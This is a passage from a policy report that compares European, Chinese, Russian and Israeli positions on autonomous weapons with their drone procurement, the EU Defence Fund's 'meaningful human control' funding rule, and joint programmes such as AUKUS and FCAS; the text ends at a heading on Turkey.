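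Britain's clearest contract for loitering munitions in this period was to supply Ukraine. In March 2025 the government signed a deal worth nearly £30 million with the British arm of Anduril for Altius 600m and 700m drones. Britain's 2022 policy opposes weapons without "context-appropriate" human involvement. If an operator makes the final decision on each target, as Anduril's chief executive has said, the purchase fits that policy. If Ukrainian crews can let the drones choose targets, it is unclear whether the purchase fits, especially since the crews are not British.

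Two other British links to attack drones are weaker evidence. British forces took part in the October 2025 trials at which the Virtus missed. Janes also reports that the defence ministry publicised plans to mass-produce thousands of AI-enabled drones in Britain, but the production is part of Helsing's own investment in the country and does not show that the ministry has ordered any.

The harshest criticism on the diplomatic side comes from Article 36, a campaign group named after the legal-review article. It published *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* after 42 states, including France, Germany and Austria, told the Geneva talks in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. The United Kingdom did not join them, although it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum. Article 36 contrasts this silence with Prime Minister Keir Starmer's speech to the UN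 General Assembly a year earlier, in which he said that armies were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. It adds that in May 2025 Britain helped to lead a joint statement in New York praising the CCW, which the group reads as an attempt to stop states discussing the subject elsewhere.

In October 2024, nearly a year before the article, a defence minister answered members of parliament who had asked whether the government supported a treaty. The minister said that the CCW's mandate was to develop "a set of elements of an instrument", and that Britain was "working constructively and proactively" to fulfil it. The minister avoided the question but described the mandate fairly. That answer became outdated when the group finished the elements in September 2026, and Britain still did not ask for a treaty.

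Article 36 is right that Britain has said more about the problem than about any solution. The charge that Britain is stifling debate is harder to prove. Britain could honestly want to keep the talks in Geneva so that Russia and the United States take part, and South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against moving them. Britain's purchases are consistent with its promises partly because it has avoided commitments that a later purchase could contradict. In 2023 it joined the United States and others in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons, but these mostly applied existing law, so a drone that passed Britain's own legal review would satisfy them.

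### France

France backs a ban, shares Germany's conditions for human control, and hosted the February 2025 meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on keeping human control over weapons with AI. Germany's ministry cites the declaration as a political commitment that the Bundeswehr must carry out.

There is public evidence that France has tested the HX-2, but none that it has bought the drone. Calibre Defence reports that in 2025 Helsing's vice-president of sales said France and several other European customers were trying it, but gave no details. Helsing has a commercial interest in making that claim. In June 2026 Helsing and Eurenco, a state-owned French explosives maker, agreed to develop a warhead for the HX-2. Großwald's *Helsing and Eurenco Develop a Sovereign Modular Explosive Warhead* says that they would build it to French military requirements first. The agreement is a memorandum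 between two companies, so it does not oblige the French state to buy anything.

The memorandum suggests that France wants control over where the explosive comes from, since the warhead was the last part of the system that depended on outside suppliers. That control would not affect who chooses the target. There is no record of a French purchase of the HX-2 that could breach France's position, and testing a weapon does not breach it. If France does order the HX-2, its own rules would probably allow even the mode in which the drone searches for tanks after its link is jammed, because the drone would count as a partially autonomous weapon whose commander set the task. French officials would have to explain how a commander stays responsible for a drone that nobody can communicate with.

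### The Netherlands and Austria

The Netherlands did not join the 42 states in September 2025, but its absence means less than Britain's because a Dutch ambassador was chairing the talks, and a chair's country usually avoids taking sides. The Netherlands supports the two-tier approach in the 2022 proposal. In 2021, two official advisory councils recommended that the country both regulate autonomous weapons and invest in them.

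The Netherlands joined the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the American uncrewed-jet programme, in October 2025. Joining gives Dutch officers access to the programme and a say in it, but is still a long way from a delivery. Unlike Germany's weapons, the jet will be developed under American rules. American officials will apply Directive 3000.09 to determine whether it counts as semi-autonomous, and could do so without applying the conditions that European governments have written down. As a party to Additional Protocol I, the Netherlands must conduct its own legal review before it adopts the jet. Any difference between the Dutch and American positions would have to emerge in that review, which need not be public. Until the Dutch government decides what the jet may attack without a pilot choosing the target, nobody can say whether the purchase fits the government's position.

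Austria has the strictest position of the five. In February 2021 its lower house, the National Council, called for a ban on autonomous weapons without human control. In an April 2024 debate, a speaker called that vote a clear basis for Austria's diplomacy (Nationalrat, 2024). The speaker called for an international instrument banning all autonomous weapons incompatible with effective human control, and warned that time to agree one was running out. Later that month the government hosted an international conference on the subject in Vienna.

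Austria has placed no order for loitering munitions on the German scale, so its diplomacy has restricted its army little. A more relevant purchase is the 36 Skyranger turrets it ordered from Rheinmetall in 2024, which mount a 30 mm gun and sensors on an armoured vehicle to shoot down drones. Drones in a mass attack arrive too fast for a crew to study each one, so the crew may want the turret to fire automatically while a soldier watches. The treaty that Austria supports would probably regulate this use rather than ban it, because the targets are machines close to the gun and a person can stop the firing. But the National Council's wording is stricter than the usual two-tier formula, and it is unclear whether a soldier who can only interrupt the gun has "effective" control. Germany will face the same question with a jammed HX-2.

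## Joint research programmes and the conditions attached to their money

In the American jet programme that the Netherlands joined, the Pentagon will classify the aircraft under its own directive. But the law that finances the European Defence Fund, the EU's main programme for joint weapons research, also sets a condition on human control. The Fund has €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, and a project normally needs at least three partners from three countries.

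### "Meaningful human control" as a funding rule

*Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which governs the European Defence Fund, bars the EU from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they select and engage. The EU may still fund early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. The regulation also bars funding for products that international law already prohibits.

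Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, explains how lawmakers arrived at this wording. Turek is a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament, writing in a personal capacity for the campaign group Article 36. The Commission's original proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in its preamble. Parliament added a ban on funding weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final text narrowed that ban by adding the word "possibility", limiting the ban to strikes on humans and exempting defensive systems.

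Under those additions, the imaginary drone C is probably eligible for funding, because its approval button offers the possibility of human control, even though software can switch the button off. Drone A hunts tanks without confirmation. Tanks have crews, but if "strikes against humans" covers only weapons that target people as such, drone A is eligible too. If the phrase covers any strike likely to kill someone, drone A is eligible only if an officer's choice of area, time and target type counts as meaningful control, a term the regulation does not define. Germany and France would probably accept that choice as meaningful control, provided the officer understood the weapon well enough.

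The exception for countermeasures matters only for a defensive system that could kill someone, for example by firing back at a launch crew. A gun that shoots down drones does not strike people, so the exclusion would not cover it anyway.

All 27 EU governments voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek argues that supporters of a treaty should build on this, since those governments have now accepted the phrase as a workable legal test. However, they accepted it for only one budget, and the regulation still allows them to use their own money to develop whatever the Fund cannot support.

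### One project, from call to grant

In January 2025 the Commission published a call for cheap loitering munitions and small attack drones that companies could mass-produce. The call had a budget of €49 million, with up to €9.8 million per project. In the shortest of three range classes, 5 to 10 km, the targets included infantry, so the exclusion clearly applied to some of the weapons. Proposals had to cover autonomous flight, target acquisition and engagement, all "with meaningful human control", and could not cover fully autonomous weapon systems.

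The call also required the weapons to have a radio link that resists jamming, which would help an operator stay in control. But they were to work in swarms and need as few operators as possible, ideally fewer than one per shot. If one operator handled four munitions that reached their targets within the same minute, the operator would have an average of 15 seconds for each decision, and the call did not specify whether that would be enough.

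Defense News (2026) reported in April that the Commission had selected four projects on loitering munitions and affordable mass drone production, named EURODAMM, LUMINA, SKYRAPTOR and TALON. Several munitions projects will pass on up to €60,000 each to start-ups and other small firms, as this call required, so TALON very probably came from it. Luxinnovation, Luxembourg's innovation agency, describes TALON in *European Defence Fund 2025* as combining "edge AI autonomy", meaning AI that runs on the device itself, with "swarm intelligence".

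TALON's consortium had to assess the ethics of its own proposal. According to Turek, the Commission asks applicants in its guidelines which functions of a weapon will be autonomous, whether AI could make it indiscriminate, and how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of a decision. Commission staff and independent experts then screen the answers. They can clear a proposal, clear it with conditions or send it for a fuller assessment. Any conditions go into the funding agreement. The Commission must reject a proposal it finds ethically unacceptable.

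The Brussels Times' *EU defence fund channels €1 billion into drones, cyber and Eastern Flank* (2026) reported that the Commission expected to sign the agreements by the end of the year. Projects under the call were expected to last about two years, so a TALON prototype is unlikely before late 2028. On the evidence ladder, TALON has reached the contract stage at best, and the contract covers development, not the delivery of weapons to an army.

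### Projects and budgets

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) lists the grants from the 2024 calls. The table shows five that relate to autonomy or guided weapons, followed by the four drone projects from the 2025 calls.

| Project | Call year | Maximum EU grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMUGS2 (Milrem, Estonia) | 2024 | €50.0 million | Uncrewed ground vehicles |
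| NINJA2 (Rheinmetall, Germany) | 2024 | €29.6 million | Precision munition that resists jamming |
| AktarEUs (MBDA, France) | 2024 | €24.1 million | Ground combat beyond line of sight |
| GARUDA (ONERA, France) | 2024 | €9.6 million | Uncrewed combat aircraft that work with others |
| SWARMER (iKnowHow, Greece) | 2024 | €5.0 million | Autonomous drone navigation |
| EURODAMM, LUMINA, SKYRAPTOR, TALON | 2025 | Probably up to €9.8 million each | Loitering munitions and mass-produced drones |

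The five 2024 grants total about €118 million, 13 per cent of the €883 million in that round. Only part of the €118 million could pay for critical functions. Despite its name, SWARMER was funded under a topic on navigation, and Defense News (2025) groups it with four other small projects on drone navigation or swarming. iMUGS2 follows an earlier EU project whose vehicle clears mines, evacuates casualties and carries supplies in Ukraine. The four 2025 projects are the best evidence that EU money supports weapons that can find targets, and their call had the strictest wording on human control.

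The European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps member states work together on defence, is also testing loitering munitions. In July its *EDA names five finalists for loitering munition challenge* (2026) announced field tests in Portugal that autumn, with Helsing among five companies competing for €1.8 million in prizes. The agency had judged entries on factors such as technical maturity, operational relevance, safety and whether the company could demonstrate the system. Human control is not on that list, though "safety" might cover some of it. The contest does not lead to a purchase, but defence ministries can use the results when they decide what to buy.

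### Has the clause stopped anything?

No project is publicly known to have been refused or redesigned because of the clause. The closest evidence is in the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), which reports that 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls went through ethics screening and that six ethics assessments followed. It does not connect any of the six to autonomous weapons.

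A refusal could also be hidden in other figures. The Commission found 15 per cent of proposals inadmissible or ineligible in 2021 and 10 per cent in 2023, but the evaluation does not break these shares down by reason, and applicants receive the reasons privately. Most rejected proposals lose to better ones. In the 2025 round, 410 proposals competed for 57 grants, according to the European Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results*.

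In May 2024 ENAAT, a European network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, requested the ethics documents on all 101 projects funded in the first two rounds. Its *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund* reproduces the request. The Commission at first withheld three of the documents it had identified. ENAAT appealed, arguing that the public had a right to know whether the EU was developing such weapons lawfully, and the Commission decided the appeal that August.

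ENAAT (2025), in a report written with the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, called the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". Companies have an interest in describing their own weapons as controllable. The outside experts are meant to correct for that, but the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in 2023 after finding that the Commission relied largely on the experts' own declarations to prevent conflicts of interest. The Commission has since agreed to check for conflicts earlier and keep structured records.

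The low number of assessments, six out of 142 screenings, could also mean that the clause works. Companies that know the rule will not spend months preparing a proposal that breaks it, and the 2025 call ruled out fully autonomous weapons before anyone applied. The conditions written into funding agreements could help to distinguish the two explanations, because a condition such as "the operator must confirm each target" would show that officials had changed a design.

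### What happens after the grant

The European Defence Fund pays for research and development but not for the production or use of weapons. The EU does not own the results, and the regulation leaves export policy to the member states. An army could therefore buy a drone that the Fund helped to develop and use it with the human approval step turned off.

The regulation attaches one lasting condition. A company must notify the Commission before it transfers ownership of the results to a country outside the scheme, and must repay the grant if the transfer harms European security interests. No similar rule requires repayment if a later version of the weapon removes human control.

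Governments are also involved well before production. For a prototype, the Fund normally pays 20 per cent of the eligible costs, or up to 55 per cent with every bonus, and the consortium must find the rest. It must also provide documents showing that at least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology. A project like TALON therefore needs governments that want the weapon, and those governments will later decide how their crews use it.

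The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), which has €1.5 billion and a work programme adopted in March 2026, goes further than the Fund by also supporting production and joint purchases. The Commission's 2024 proposal for EDIP repeated the Fund's exclusion of lethal autonomous weapons almost word for word. The exclusion should matter more in EDIP, because a factory makes a particular version of a weapon with its own set of operating modes.

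SAFE, the EU's largest new source of defence money, was adopted in May 2025 and lends governments up to €150 billion for weapons, including drones. Its main conditions concern suppliers. Generally, no more than 35 per cent of the cost of a product's components can come from outside the EU and a few partner countries. For the more complex systems, the supplier must also be able to change the design without a foreign government's permission. Neither condition covers whether a person or the weapon picks the target, so a borrower's own policy and legal review would probably decide that. Germany, which ordered loitering munitions from three companies this year, did not apply for a loan.

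### AUKUS trials

AUKUS is a security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its Pillar II covers advanced technology such as AI. At a trial in England in April 2023, drones from the three countries jointly searched for and tracked military vehicles. Engineers exchanged AI models between the countries' systems and retrained some of the models while the drones were flying. A trial in South Australia later that year tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack.

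The three governments have not published a common rule on human control for this work, and each applies its own policy to its own forces. Their positions are close enough that they have had little need for a common rule, and all three sponsored the 2023 draft articles in Geneva.

Exchanging models makes that division harder to maintain. If a British drone ran a target-recognition model trained in the United States, British lawyers would have to review a weapon whose errors depended on data they might not have seen. Australia, which is also a party to Additional Protocol I, would face the same problem. The announcements of the 2023 trials described finding and tracking targets, so they are evidence of joint work on identification but not on autonomous strikes.

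### The drones that will fly with new fighters

France, Germany and Spain planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) as a crewed fighter, a family of uncrewed aircraft and a network to connect them. Its partners have more similar written positions than those of any other joint programme. France and Germany share the conditions for human control that the German defence ministry published in April, and Spain also wants prohibitions and regulation. Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE have run an expert forum since 2019 on the responsible use of new technology in FCAS. The forum's published papers do not bind the governments.

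The fighter itself was in serious trouble by early 2026. Dassault and Airbus could not agree on who would lead its development, and the governments missed their own end-of-2025 deadline for deciding on the next phase. In February Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly questioned whether Germany needed the same aircraft as France, whose version must carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier. Human control played no visible part in the dispute, which was about industrial leadership and military requirements. Uncrewed aircraft could go ahead without a shared fighter.

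Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a competing fighter, due in 2035, under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Their positions on autonomy differ more than those of the rival programme's partners. Italy supports the two-tier approach, and Britain has no working definition of an autonomous weapon. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. The joint agency manages development but does not command aircraft, so each air force will set its own rules of engagement.

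GCAP's uncrewed aircraft may not be a shared product. Britain has its own programme for drones that accompany fighters, and in December 2023 Japan agreed to research AI for such drones with the United States. Japan would then have to decide whether to buy the function in American software that lets a pilot delegate the choice of targets, or leave it out. That decision could test Japan's promise more than its GCAP partners do.

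### Drones and data from Ukraine

Joint production with Ukraine has moved faster than any of these programmes. In 2025 Britain agreed to manufacture Octopus, a Ukrainian-designed drone that intercepts other drones, and to send the output to Ukraine. Because Octopus attacks machines, it raises fewer questions about human control than a munition that targets soldiers. Ukrainian commanders decide how their crews use the strike drones that partners make for Ukraine. A partner government can set conditions in a contract or an export licence, but these are rarely public.

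A December 2025 amendment opened the Fund to Ukraine on terms that the EU and Ukraine still have to agree. Ukrainian firms can already be subcontractors or receive the small grants for start-ups. A firm that works on a funded project must comply with the exclusion on that project, but not in the rest of its business.

The European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025) reports that Ukrainian forces use surveillance and threat-recognition tools from AI4DEF, a project funded under a forerunner of the Fund. Recognising threats is part of identifying a target. Ukrainian practice, not the Commission's ethics procedure, determines whether a person checks the results before a strike.

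In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies the chance to train AI models on annotated images from combat flights, through a platform meant to keep the sensitive databases themselves closed. A model trained on these images learns to recognise a tank under trees or smoke. Depending on the software around it, the model can then propose targets to an operator or trigger a strike directly. A condition on human control would therefore have to cover the finished weapons as well as the data, but the public descriptions of the offer concentrate on security.

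### Do partners loosen or tighten each other's rules?

Critics of joint programmes suspect that they let a government share in building a weapon it would not build alone. The Commission writes in its report that the Fund helps states develop capabilities that "might be difficult or even impossible to achieve by a single country", which offers the critics some support. But the Commission is referring to cost and technical difficulty, not to a state's objections to a weapon.

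Austria has placed no large order for loitering munitions and wants strict rules on them, but like every member state it helps pay for their development through the EU budget, which finances TALON. It cannot veto the European Defence Fund's work programmes, because a committee of member states approves them by qualified majority. Funding TALON does not contradict Austria's position, since the call required meaningful human control, but Austria will have little influence over how other armies use the resulting weapons.

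The best evidence for the opposite argument, that partners make each other stricter, comes from the same Fund. Companies from countries with no published rule on autonomous weapons must meet the EU's condition to get the money, and the 2025 call turned that condition into a design requirement. In AUKUS, FCAS and GCAP, no published rule obliges a partner to adopt another's limits. The strictest government can keep a function out of its own aircraft or refuse to pay for it, but the others can still add it to theirs.

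The Fund therefore probably leads to weapons designed for stricter control, but the governments that buy them decide whether to keep that control in place. How strict the designs are depends on what officials accept as meaningful control, which they have not explained publicly. Turek proposes inviting them to the international talks to describe how they apply the test. They could do so without revealing any company's design, for instance by publishing the standard conditions in their funding agreements.

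## China, Russia, Israel, Turkey, India and Pakistan

China, Russia, Israel, Turkey, India and Pakistan publish far less about the weapons they buy than the European Defence Fund does about its grants, for which it releases the call texts, amounts and winners. India publishes the most of the six. Outsiders piece together the rest from tender notices, company brochures, arms fairs, parades, export records, state media and wreckage. On this evidence, none of the six has clearly broken its own declared position. Russia, Israel, Turkey and India have promised so little that a purchase could hardly contradict their positions. China has promised human control without defining it, and Pakistan wants a treaty but gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

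### Evidence in place of budgets

Tender notices are the closest thing to a budget. A military unit asking companies for software has little reason to exaggerate, since it will have to pay for whatever it describes. A notice that names the winning bidder is evidence of a contract. But armed forces keep their most sensitive purchases secret, so the weapons that matter most to this report are the most likely to be missing from the notices.

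Company brochures tend to overstate autonomy. A manufacturer that calls a drone "autonomous" may mean only that it flies between points on a map, and the vagueness helps sales. In 2019 the Chinese company Ziyan advertised its Blowfish, an armed helicopter drone, as able to carry out precision strikes autonomously. A buyer could not tell from this description whether a person picked the target.

An exhibit at an arms fair proves at least that someone has built the weapon or a model of it. In *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, Zhao (2026) calls the air show at Zhuhai in southern China the only regular event where the public can look closely at Chinese military hardware, particularly export models. China's own forces may fly versions with different software. According to Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays* (2026), China uses the show to impress domestic audiences and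 foreign governments and to win export orders. Governments choose what appears in parades and on state television for much the same reasons.

Export records are more dependable because two governments are involved, and the buyer or a third country often reveals what the seller does not disclose. They cover quantities and dates but rarely software. Wreckage is the best physical evidence, though an enemy usually recovers it and decides what to show.

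| Source | That a state has the weapon | Who picks the target | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender and award notices | Good for small purchases | Fair | Secret purchases are missing |
| Company brochures | Poor | Poor | Sellers use "autonomous" loosely |
| Arms fairs | Fair | Poor | Export models and mock-ups |
| Parades | Good for a few units | Poor | The government picks and rehearses everything |
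| Export records | Good | Poor | No information on software or modes |
| State media | Fair | Poor | Edited footage of staged tests |
| Recovered hardware | Very good | Fair | The finder is often at war with the owner |

### China's two promises

In Geneva, China proposes to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those with all five features on its list, such as being impossible to stop. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that China kept this requirement through the 2025 talks, and calls it a comfortable position that leaves many weapons China is developing outside the ban. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated its support for negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". The next month China abstained on the General Assembly resolution that 156 states supported.

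China made another, broader promise on 11 March 2026, when defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control and criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. The remark was therefore partly a criticism of the United States, and Jiang did not explain what human control would require of China.

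The proposed ban would place few limits on China's commanders. The promise of human control could rule out much more, but only if it sets a specific requirement, such as a person approving each target.

China is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review the legality of new weapons. The Lieber Institute says China discloses very little about those reviews, so outsiders have to rely on procurement notices and public displays.

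### What Chinese tenders ask for

In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, analysed 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment. It drew them from more than 66,000 procurement records that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state arms companies published in 2020. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles, including drone swarms, made up more than a third of the contracts. Command software and automated targeting software were the rarest purchases, and most of those systems seemed designed to help people make decisions. The contracts did not suggest a focus on lethal autonomous weapons.

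For a later and larger study from the centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They searched by keyword, used language models to sort the results and extract prices and winners, and checked a sample by hand. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

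State-owned arms groups led the list of 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) among the biggest winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. Many of these firms also sell to civilian customers. A drone maker that does so can develop image recognition for one market and sell it in the other, so the military contract alone may not describe everything the software can do.

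The number of notices from May to December rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The study compares only these months because some notices from early 2023 are missing.

The Chinese total of $535.5 million is not comparable to the $54.6 billion American drone request because it leaves out secret contracts, which probably include most sizable weapons. It is therefore better evidence of how the PLA buys than of how much it spends.

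In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied requests, which contain more technical detail than awards. They drew on more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from the same two years and manually reviewed a large subset. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The PLA wanted software to merge intelligence from many sources, find American ships and submarines, and support decisions on targets. They link the interest in decision support to the PLA's doubts about its own officers' judgment, which it hopes software can supplement.

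One request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The study does not record who would choose their targets. It found no requests for major weapons systems. It left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later research, although these matter most for comparing China's statements with its drones. The quotations are hard to check from outside the centre because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite individual documents.

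Counts of these purchases vary widely with the method. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, found 1,617 tenders by searching more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020 for the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". The Georgetown researchers found more than five times as many in two years, partly because they also counted items such as virtual reality equipment and data management. China has issued thousands of military AI tenders, but that total gives almost no information about weapons.

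A Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025) found evidence closer to the critical functions, including two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. Beihang University, which has close ties to the military, also filed a patent for using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to improve swarm decisions against small drones and light aircraft. Patents are weaker evidence than tenders because an inventor can patent something no army ever buys. Drones that recognise and track targets may also still need a person to approve the strike.

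The public documents show that the PLA buys a good deal of AI to help people find and choose targets, a use the Geneva talks do not cover. The documents contain much less about weapons that choose targets on their own, and it is unclear whether this reflects Chinese practice or secrecy. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because reliable and systematic information is lacking.

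### Swarms on Chinese television

Two weeks after Jiang's remarks, on 25 March 2026, Chinese state television broadcast what it called the first full demonstration of Atlas, a drone swarm system from CETC. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes the footage. The system searched a range containing three similar-looking targets, identified one as the command vehicle and launched its drones, which locked onto the vehicle in flight and hit it. An engineer told viewers that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the vehicle and would now carry out "an autonomous strike".

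The footage shows an operator at work but does not establish whether that person approved the strike. The word "autonomously" also leaves unclear whether a person or the software chose the target. If the operator ordered an attack on the one command vehicle at that spot, a person had arguably determined a specific target, as in Norway's example of an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate. If the operator told the swarm to attack any command vehicle in the area, the software chose the target, as with drone A.

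Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so it can launch all of them in under two and a half minutes. One operator can manage up to 96 drones. If strike drones reached different targets three seconds apart, as they launched, the operator would have three seconds to approve each attack. Real missions would also include reconnaissance and jamming drones, and many drones might attack one target, so the operator could have more time. But a person could not carefully review dozens of separate targets at a rate of one every three seconds.

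CETC has since given a more sober account of Chinese swarms. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang Rui, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, summarises the company's assessment that China has mastered formation flying, path planning and the division of tasks among drones of one type. CETC says the swarms can handle everything from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment, but still struggle with small targets against cluttered backgrounds, with mixed groups of drones, and with jamming of those groups. It also complained that the industry had put hype ahead of results. These admissions make the assessment more credible than the television footage, though CETC also wants more money for research and testing.

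The company called "fully autonomous online evolution" the next frontier, which shows that some Chinese engineers want something close to the learning feature on China's own list of what makes a weapon unacceptable. A swarm that learned this way would still fall outside the proposed ban if an operator could stop it, because the ban covers only weapons with all five features on the list.

The term "swarm" can also mislead. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that current technology is best described as one operator controlling several platforms. Atlas fits that description well, because its 96 drones may still be carrying out one person's order even though they keep formation and share positions.

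### From the parade ground to the air show

In September 2025 China paraded new uncrewed aircraft through Beijing, including several designs apparently meant to fly with crewed fighters. The government's information office said all the equipment on show came from main battle systems in active service. Janes took the display as a sign that specialised air force and navy units were adopting some of the drones.

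J. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*, said the numbers on the aircraft might mean that a brigade was using them, perhaps only for tests. Dahm saw no sign that frontline units facing Taiwan or the South China Sea had them in quantity. Chinese state media, which have reason to boast, said that the more advanced drones would be able to strike without human guidance in the future.

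Sometimes the inference rests on little evidence. Defense-Aerospace's *PLAAF Reveals GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Flying With J-20 Fighter* concludes that regular units now fly the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone. It bases this partly on the fact that the air force has stopped using its name for the early demonstrators. Official footage of the drone flying beside crewed jets supports the conclusion. Neither the name change nor the footage shows what the drone may attack without a pilot's order.

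The next Zhuhai show was due to open on 7 December 2026. Liang Rui's *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* describes one planned exhibit, Hongshan, a system from a state-owned aerospace company that connects drones, ground vehicles and boats and uses AI to generate strike plans. Hongshan is more relevant to human control than any aircraft in the announced programme. The company planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia about 2,600 kilometres away.

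A Chinese military commentator, Song Zhongping, told the Global Times that such distances require autonomous decision-making at the far end to make up for satellite delays. This engineering argument applies to any military that wants to command drones from far away. It also means that a system with a human commander may still leave the last decision to a machine. The announcement does not specify which decisions Hongshan would leave to the machines.

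As far as anyone can tell, none of these systems has all five features, so China's purchases do not contradict its proposed ban. If China's promise of human control means that a person must approve each target, the Atlas demonstration raises reasonable doubt about whether China is keeping it, but does not prove a breach. If the promise means that a commander sets the task and can call the drones back, Atlas could probably comply.

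### Russia

Russia has said that it sees no need for new limits, and its procurement seems consistent with that view. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* explains that Russia holds the commander who assigns a mission responsible under international humanitarian law. A Russian commander who sent a drone to find and attack tanks within a set area would satisfy this position by taking responsibility for the order.

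Evidence of what Russia buys comes mostly from its leaders' speeches, leaks and the battlefield, because the government classifies close to a third of its planned federal spending. President Vladimir Putin said in September 2024 that Russia had supplied about 140,000 drones to its forces in 2023 and planned to make roughly ten times as many in 2024. In April 2025 he put the 2024 total at more than 1.5 million. He also said that troops were receiving about 4,000 first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by video, each day, and that this was still too few. A leader at war has reason to inflate such numbers, but Putin's admission of a shortage makes it less likely that he invented them outright.

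Leaked documents describe a Russian deal with Iran, worth about $1.7 billion, to build the Shahed attack drone at a factory in Yelabuga, Tatarstan, with a target of 6,000 drones by 2025. Russia calls its version the Geran. The leak is strong evidence because the documents set out prices, quantities and production stages for internal use, and wreckage in Ukraine later confirmed that Russia was making the drone.

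Russia has also reorganised its forces around these weapons. The defence ministry proposed a separate branch for uncrewed systems in December 2024, and in November 2025 an officer of the new branch announced that it had been formed. Ukrainian officials say Russia plans for the branch to have about 165,000 people in 2026. If that is roughly right, Russia is recruiting very large numbers of drone crews, which suggests it does not plan to do without operators soon.

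None of this is good evidence that Russia is buying autonomous weapons in quantity. A pilot steers a first-person-view drone, and the basic Geran flies to coordinates entered before launch. The best public hint of Russian ambitions in 2019 was publicity describing the Lancet, a loitering munition from a company in the Kalashnikov group, as able to find and hit a target in a given area on its own. Drones captured in Ukraine since then are a better guide to what such software does.

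Russia's purchases closely match its declarations, but the match is easy to achieve because Russia wants to decide for itself what counts as human control. Only restraint would be surprising, and the production figures contain no sign of it.

### Israel's radar hunters

Israel exported a weapon that selects its own targets decades before most governments had a position on such weapons. The Harpy, made by the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries, is a drone that attacks radars. Its crew programs a search area and launches it from a truck. The Harpy then circles, detects radar signals and compares them with a stored library. When it finds a match, it dives on the source without anyone having to approve that particular target.

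The Harpy works much like drone A, except that it finds targets by radio signal instead of by picture. This makes identification easier, since air-defence radars have distinctive signals and civilians do not operate them. However, the signal does not show who is near the radar. A crew could launch the Harpy over a desert air-defence site with few doubts, but if the radar were beside a hospital, the crew would have to judge the risk to people nearby.

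Export records are the best evidence on the Harpy, an Israeli drone. China, India, Turkey, South Korea and Chile all bought it. Israel does not routinely publish such sales, and the Chinese one became widely known when the United States objected in 2004 and 2005 to Israel's work on Harpys that China had already received. At a parade in 2017, China showed a truck-launched anti-radar drone that closely resembles the Harpy.

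That Chinese drone is probably a clearer case of a weapon selecting its own target than anything in the Atlas footage. It does not meet China's definition of an unacceptable weapon, because it attacks only one kind of target and does not learn. But if Jiang's "human control" meant that a person approves each target, a radar-seeking drone like this would be hard to reconcile with it.

Israel's later Harop gives the operator a larger role. The operator can watch video from the drone's camera, choose the target and abort the attack. The change makes sense because the Harop may attack vehicles or buildings, and identifying the right ones is much harder than homing in on radars. Newer weapons of this kind have therefore not always involved people less.

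Israel has opposed stronger terms in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, so selling the Harpy does not break any promise it has made. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would cover the Harpy, an old weapon that hunts radars, but not Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli software that has proposed targets in Gaza.

### Turkey and the Kargu-2

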